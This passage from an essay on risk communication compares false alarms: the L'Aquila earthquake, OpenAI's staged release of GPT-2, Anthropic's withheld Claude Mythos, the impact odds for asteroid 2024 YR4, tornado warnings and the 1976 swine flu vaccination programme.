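The first verdict also gave Italian officials reason to expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm, the opposite of what climate scientists usually expect. In 2013, while the verdict still stood, the authorities warned people in Garfagnana of a possible earthquake. Residents slept in cars and schools, staff evacuated hospitals, and nothing happened. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes Franco Gabrielli, Bertolaso's successor, who called such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence".

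### Separating the estimate from the decision

A few weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government asked ten scientists from nine countries, led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan, how to do better. They recommended publishing earthquake probabilities continuously, including in quiet periods. People who see the usual figure every week can recognise a hundredfold increase, and officials do not have to introduce an unfamiliar kind of information during a crisis.

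They also recommended setting thresholds for action in advance, by comparing the costs and benefits of each precaution. California already had four alert levels for its most dangerous fault, based on the chance of a major earthquake within three days. The lowest level starts at 0.1% and the highest at 25%, which no forecast had reached in nearly 20 years. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for officials to choose ones that suit the message they want to send.

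Jordan's main lesson was that scientists should estimate the danger and officials should decide what to do about it. Bengio draws a similar distinction, but Jordan wanted institutions to assign the two roles to different people. Scientists would then have no reason to understate a probability to prevent panic, and officials would have to defend their decisions as their own.

Italy adopted part of this plan. By 2014 its seismologists had built the country's first official forecasting system, but in its early years they gave the forecasts to the Civil Protection Department and not to the public. Residents therefore still could not compare the risk in an alarming week with the risk in an ordinary one.

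Critics have called such forecasting ineffective, distracting and dangerous, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *NIST*. The worry about distraction is reasonable, because strong buildings protect people whether or not anyone forecasts an earthquake. Jordan and colleagues agree that building codes matter most, and admit that nobody has convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add. In *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014) reply that people constantly have to make decisions about earthquakes and need forecasts over periods from days to decades.

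Other seismologists object that the probabilities are less objective than they look. Large earthquakes are so rare that estimating their rates reliably would require records over geological time, so the figures depend partly on which model a scientist prefers. Jordan and colleagues want researchers to keep testing their models against new earthquakes. This works well for small shocks, but there are about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6, so researchers can test a model many times without learning much about how well it forecasts the earthquakes that kill people.

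Jordan and colleagues proposed that the expert panel report directly to the head of the Civil Protection Department, and that the department inform the public. But in 2009 the head was Bertolaso, who had planned the reassuring message before the experts met. Separating the roles would not have prevented the false reassurance unless the scientists could also publish their estimate themselves and correct an official who misrepresented it.

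## Two alarms that passed: GPT-2 and asteroid 2024 YR4

The officials in L'Aquila were anxious to avoid a false alarm. Two recent warnings that came to nothing had very different effects on the reputations of the people who gave them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published the model nine months later, and critics still bring up the episode when an AI company calls a model dangerous. In February 2025 space agencies announced a 3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. They withdrew the warning within a week, with little visible damage to their credibility.

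### A language model held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening with several plausible paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper instead.

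OpenAI's announcement was fairly modest. It called the decision an experiment and said, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI accepted that other researchers could build a similar model, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It also described the model's faults, such as writing about fires that burn under water, and reported that only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable even on popular topics.

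Journalists made the claim much stronger. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". RubicOnline (2026) mentions a *Guardian* headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. When the full model came out in November, a headline in The Verge (2019) called it the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share". OpenAI's announcement contains no such phrase.

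OpenAI was partly to blame. The EFF, an American digital rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write convincing text, but not that a shortage of such text was holding propagandists back. It also did not estimate how likely misuse was.

OpenAI released the model in stages. The February version had 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A version with 345 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. From May, outside partners could study the larger versions before their public release.

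When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the fear was unfounded, because the public had only had access to smaller versions until then, and the company admitted it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners had also shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

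A survey by Cornell University researchers gave a better reason to publish the full model. People rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version that had been public since August. Publishing the full model therefore added little to any existing risk.

OpenAI had also built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the program too unreliable to use alone. If 100 of every 10,000 articles come from the model, and the program also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, it will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones. More than four in five of its alarms will then be false.

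### A false alarm or a rehearsal

Some researchers thought OpenAI had been sensibly cautious, while others dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the company's approach as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI work, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a language model in stages, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

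The delay did little harm, but it may also have achieved little. The engineer Chip Huyen pointed out at the time that others could easily replicate the work. If one precaution does a tenth as much harm as another but works a tenth as often, both become worthwhile at the same probability of danger, so the delay's low harm does not show that it was justified. Huyen thought the delay was mainly valuable as a precedent, but for years few companies followed it. Most tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

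In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, which immediately drew comparisons with GPT-2. Only selected organisations, such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, received access, to find and fix security flaws. According to The Decoder, the evidence was much better this time. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution was warranted in this case.

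Two months later Anthropic released the model to the public with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, took this as proof that the company had "played the media like a fiddle". He noted that some signatories of the GPT-2 announcement now work at Anthropic, and that the company's valuation rose after the warning. He called the pattern "scare, hype, release".

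The overlap in staff and the financial motive are good reasons to examine such a warning closely. The release is poor evidence against it, because Anthropic had said from the start that it would make models like Mythos widely available once it had better safeguards. An honest company and a cynical one would both have eventually released the model. Telling them apart requires checking whether the flaws were real, which the software's maintainers can do.

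One false alarm should also lower a listener's trust only slightly. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or to exaggerate for publicity, and that 30% of a careful company's warnings come true but only 5% of an exaggerating one's. The first warning then has a 17.5% chance of being true. If it proves false, the chance that the company is careful drops to 42%, and the next warning has about a 16% chance of being true. After ten false alarms in a row, that chance would still be about 6%. The GPT-2 alarm is therefore a weak reason to dismiss warnings about Mythos, and an even weaker reason to dismiss warnings from people who had nothing to do with either.

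### A 3% chance of impact

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and found that it might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, traces how the estimated chance of impact changed. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the last few figures.

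| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
| January 29 | 1.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

Astronomers rate such dangers on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 when its impact probability passed 1%. Level 3 is for asteroids with at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Such asteroids merit the attention of the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. No asteroid had been rated so high since Apophis in 2004. The asteroid was back at level 0 by February 25.

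### Why the probability rose before it fell

Astronomers do not know an asteroid's path exactly, so they work out all the paths that fit their observations. On the day of the possible impact, these paths put the asteroid somewhere along a long, thin strip of space. The chance of an impact is the share of the strip that the Earth covers. New observations rule out parts of the strip. If the Earth is still on the remaining strip, it covers a larger share of it, so the probability goes up. If the observations rule out the part where the Earth is, the probability drops to zero.

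Suppose the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long, every position on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. The chance of an impact is then 1%. Suppose also that each new set of observations cuts a tenth off the remaining strip.

| Number of cuts | Length of the strip | Chance the Earth is still on it | Chance of impact if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300,000 km | 100% | 1% |
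| 1 | 1,170,000 km | 90% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 768,000 km | 59% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 453,000 km | 35% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 158,000 km | 12% | 8.2% |

Any single cut will probably miss the Earth and push the figure up a little. But the cuts continue, and sooner or later one of them will most likely remove the Earth. (In reality the middle of the strip is more likely than the ends, and observations don't remove neat tenths, but the principle is the same.)

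This is consistent with Carlsmith's rule about predictable revisions, because a likely small rise balances an unlikely large fall. In each row of the table, the last two percentages multiply to 1%, so the average of the possible future estimates is always the present one. The rule still limits how far astronomers can expect the figure to rise. On February 6, when the European Space Agency (ESA) put the probability at 1.8%, the chance of it reaching 2% could be as high as 90%, but the chance of it reaching 3.1% could be at most 58%.

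NASA's specialists made forecasts of this kind about their own estimate. In January Davide Farnocchia took orbits that fitted the observations so far, simulated what telescopes would see if each orbit were correct, and calculated the impact probability those new observations would give. He told NASA that the figure had a 70% chance of passing 1%, probably in late February or early March. It passed 1% in late January.

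### What the agencies said in advance

While the impact probability was still rising, the public heard that it would probably fall later. On January 29, ESA (2025) wrote that an asteroid's impact probability "often rises at first before quickly dropping to zero". A week later, ESA expected the figure to keep "first rising and then falling" in the coming weeks if this asteroid followed the pattern of earlier ones. On February 18, when the figure reached a record for an asteroid of this size, ESA (2025) called the rise "an expected result" and explained that the region where the asteroid might pass was shrinking, so the Earth filled a larger share of it. Newser's *Nevermind on Those 2032 Asteroid Collision Odds* reports that Paul Chodas, who runs NASA's centre for near-Earth objects, told the Associated Press that nobody should worry about the rise.

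The Torino scale contained the same message in its description of level 3, according to which new observations will most likely bring the asteroid down to level 0. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, told Live Science in *Just the tip of the iceberg* that this outcome was "pre-baked" into the description.

The agencies were also careful not to give the all-clear too early. Astronomers searched old images for the asteroid, because a sighting from years earlier would have let them calculate its path much more precisely. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes four images from 2016 that covered the place where the asteroid would have been if it was going to hit the Earth. Several people examined them and found nothing. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up, so the team did not treat the empty images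 as proof that it would miss. Officials in L'Aquila, by contrast, treated the lack of a reliable prediction as good news.

Toshi Hirabayashi, a planetary scientist, was less impressed. He argued in The Conversation that an impact probability without context may not give people useful guidance, and that agencies could wait for more data or use other measures before adding to fear and confusion. The public does need the context, but waiting would have been difficult because the observations were public and anyone with the right skills could calculate the risk. If the agencies had kept quiet, readers would have had only unofficial maps to go by. One amateur posted a fairly accurate map of the possible impact sites online, and a newspaper then redrew it to run through several countries that were not on the original.

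The agencies did delay the expensive decisions. The group that plans space missions against asteroids could have started work once the probability of impact passed 1%, but chose to wait until late April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Waiting would have lost little time if the danger had proved real.

After February only the Moon was still at risk. Its chance of being hit rose from 0.8% in mid-February to 4.3% in June 2025, for the same reason as before. An impact could have thrown up debris that endangered satellites. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look, but the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid in February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reported that the risk was gone. The asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, give or take 800, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the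 Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

### Who could check the warnings

Calling 2024 YR4 a false alarm is a little unfair. The asteroid will not hit Earth, but asteroids with a 3% chance of impact should miss 97 times in 100, so the astronomers made no mistake. Nobody can check the 3% against past cases, because only two asteroids have come close to that figure in over twenty years. People trust it because it follows from well-tested physics and measurements of the asteroid's position.

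Outsiders could also check the warning. Micheli and colleagues count 504 observations from 63 stations, which anyone can download. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and an Italian group, calculated the risk separately and on February 18 put it at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. They checked one another's data but kept their own methods, which gives some protection against an error in any one of them, though not against a mistake they all shared.

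OpenAI's warning was much harder to check. Researchers could measure how credible GPT-2's text was and how often a program could detect it, but not how many people would misuse it. The company also withheld the model, which outsiders needed to test its claim. Any company that keeps a dangerous model to itself has this problem, and the best available remedy is to let independent experts study the model first. OpenAI began doing this in May 2019, three months after the headlines.

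OpenAI had said that it might change its mind, but not what would lead it to do so. A reader in November could not tell whether the release meant that the fear had been groundless, that the risk had been acceptable all along, or that others had caught up. If the company had written in February, "We will publish the full model if people find it hardly more convincing than the smaller ones," the release would have looked like the result of a test instead of a retreat. The AI 2027 group had similar trouble with headlines when it revised its forecast dates, although forecasters should expect to make such revisions.

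Researchers who warn of extinction can follow the agencies in explaining their methods and saying in advance that their estimates may change. But nobody has a measurement of the danger from AI comparable to the observations of 2024 YR4. Each night of observations narrowed the range of paths the asteroid might take, and everyone agreed on how to use the data.

### Whether people stop listening

Grandori and Guagenti thought that a false alert in L'Aquila would have done almost no harm, but evidence from American tornadoes suggests that repeated false alerts do some. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Nationally, around three in four warnings are false alarms. After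 allowing for other influences, such as tornado strength, they found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

This was not an experiment, so places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the result held up when they defined the ratio over different areas and periods. It is consistent with people being slower to shelter after they have sheltered for nothing several times. The effect is serious but limited, since many people still take cover even where most warnings are false.

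Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms lead to about as many deaths as longer warning times prevent. Forecasters who issue more warnings miss fewer tornadoes but raise more false alarms, so they needed better forecasts to reduce deaths, not just more or fewer warnings.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect by experiment. Participants acted as officials deciding each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. Participants received a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and some groups got more false alarms than others. People followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the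 advice more often and made better decisions.

The costs involved in such a task explain why. Suppose treating the roads costs 1 unit and an untreated icy road costs 6. Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 17%, so even perfect advice will often lead to treatment on nights when nothing freezes. Each of these nights looks like a mistake to someone who hears only "treat the roads", but someone who hears "there is a 30% chance of freezing" knows that most such nights will stay above zero.

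These findings fit the experiments on admitted uncertainty, in which giving a numerical range did little harm to trust. They also support the agencies' decision to publish the asteroid's probability. But participants in the road experiment saw dozens of outcomes and could learn from experience what a 30% chance means. People can't learn about extinction risk this way, so a listener who hears "more than 10%" and is still alive ten years later may conclude that the warning was wrong, even though survival was always the more likely outcome.

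### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of early regulation often say that it is full of false alarms. They object in particular to the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the evidence of harm is complete. *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined the cases that critics cite, and *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) returned to them in a report for the European Environment Agency. The researchers found 88 warnings that someone had called a groundless scare, a hoax or a myth. According to Dialogue Earth's summary, they accepted only four as false alarms. About a third of the cases had evidence of a real risk, and in another third "the jury is still out". Most of the rest fit neither description, for example because regulators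 had never acted on the warning.

Hansen and Tickner started with a list of complaints rather than following all warnings or regulations to see what happened. Their four out of 88, or less than 5%, is therefore not the rate at which precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Critics presumably complained about the cases they thought weakest, which makes it more striking that so few of the complaints were right. But the list would have missed false alarms that caused little fuss and warnings that scientists quietly dropped after a few months.

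The share of false alarms also depends on how the many undecided cases are counted. Among the roughly 33 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as real risks or false alarms, the four false alarms make up 12%. If every undecided case proves harmless, the share among all 88 rises to about 38%. Classifying a case also takes judgement. Pathologists disagreed about the slides of rat liver, and researchers who favour precaution may classify cases differently from its critics.

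A real risk can also lead to a bad regulation. If a chemical causes one death in a century and banning it costs billions, Hansen and Tickner would have to class the warning as justified, though the ban would be a poor use of money. Their review is good evidence against the claim that most famous warnings were imaginary, but regulators can't use it to estimate how often future precautions will be worth their cost, and we can learn little from it about AI.

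### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Researchers could measure the cost of one of the four accepted false alarms. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States and asked Congress for $135 million to fund it.

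The pandemic never came, and the virus did not spread beyond the base. Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people between October and December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. About 30 of the vaccinated people who developed the disorder died.

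The decision in March was easier to defend than the outcome suggests. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic, that it would have killed 100,000 Americans, and that vaccination would have saved half of them. The programme would have saved 1,000 lives on average, far more than it killed. If we compare only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 0.06%.

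But the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared, as some scientists suggested at the time. Others replied that influenza might spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and that immunity takes about two weeks to develop. That argument was strong in March but much weaker by October, because months of searching had found no other outbreak.

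In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by the government, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for not planning to reconsider the programme as it went on. Officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, and had not settled what evidence would lead them to stop before vaccinating anyone. So they went ahead in the autumn although the danger looked smaller than in the spring, and suspended the programme only when the vaccine seemed to be doing harm.
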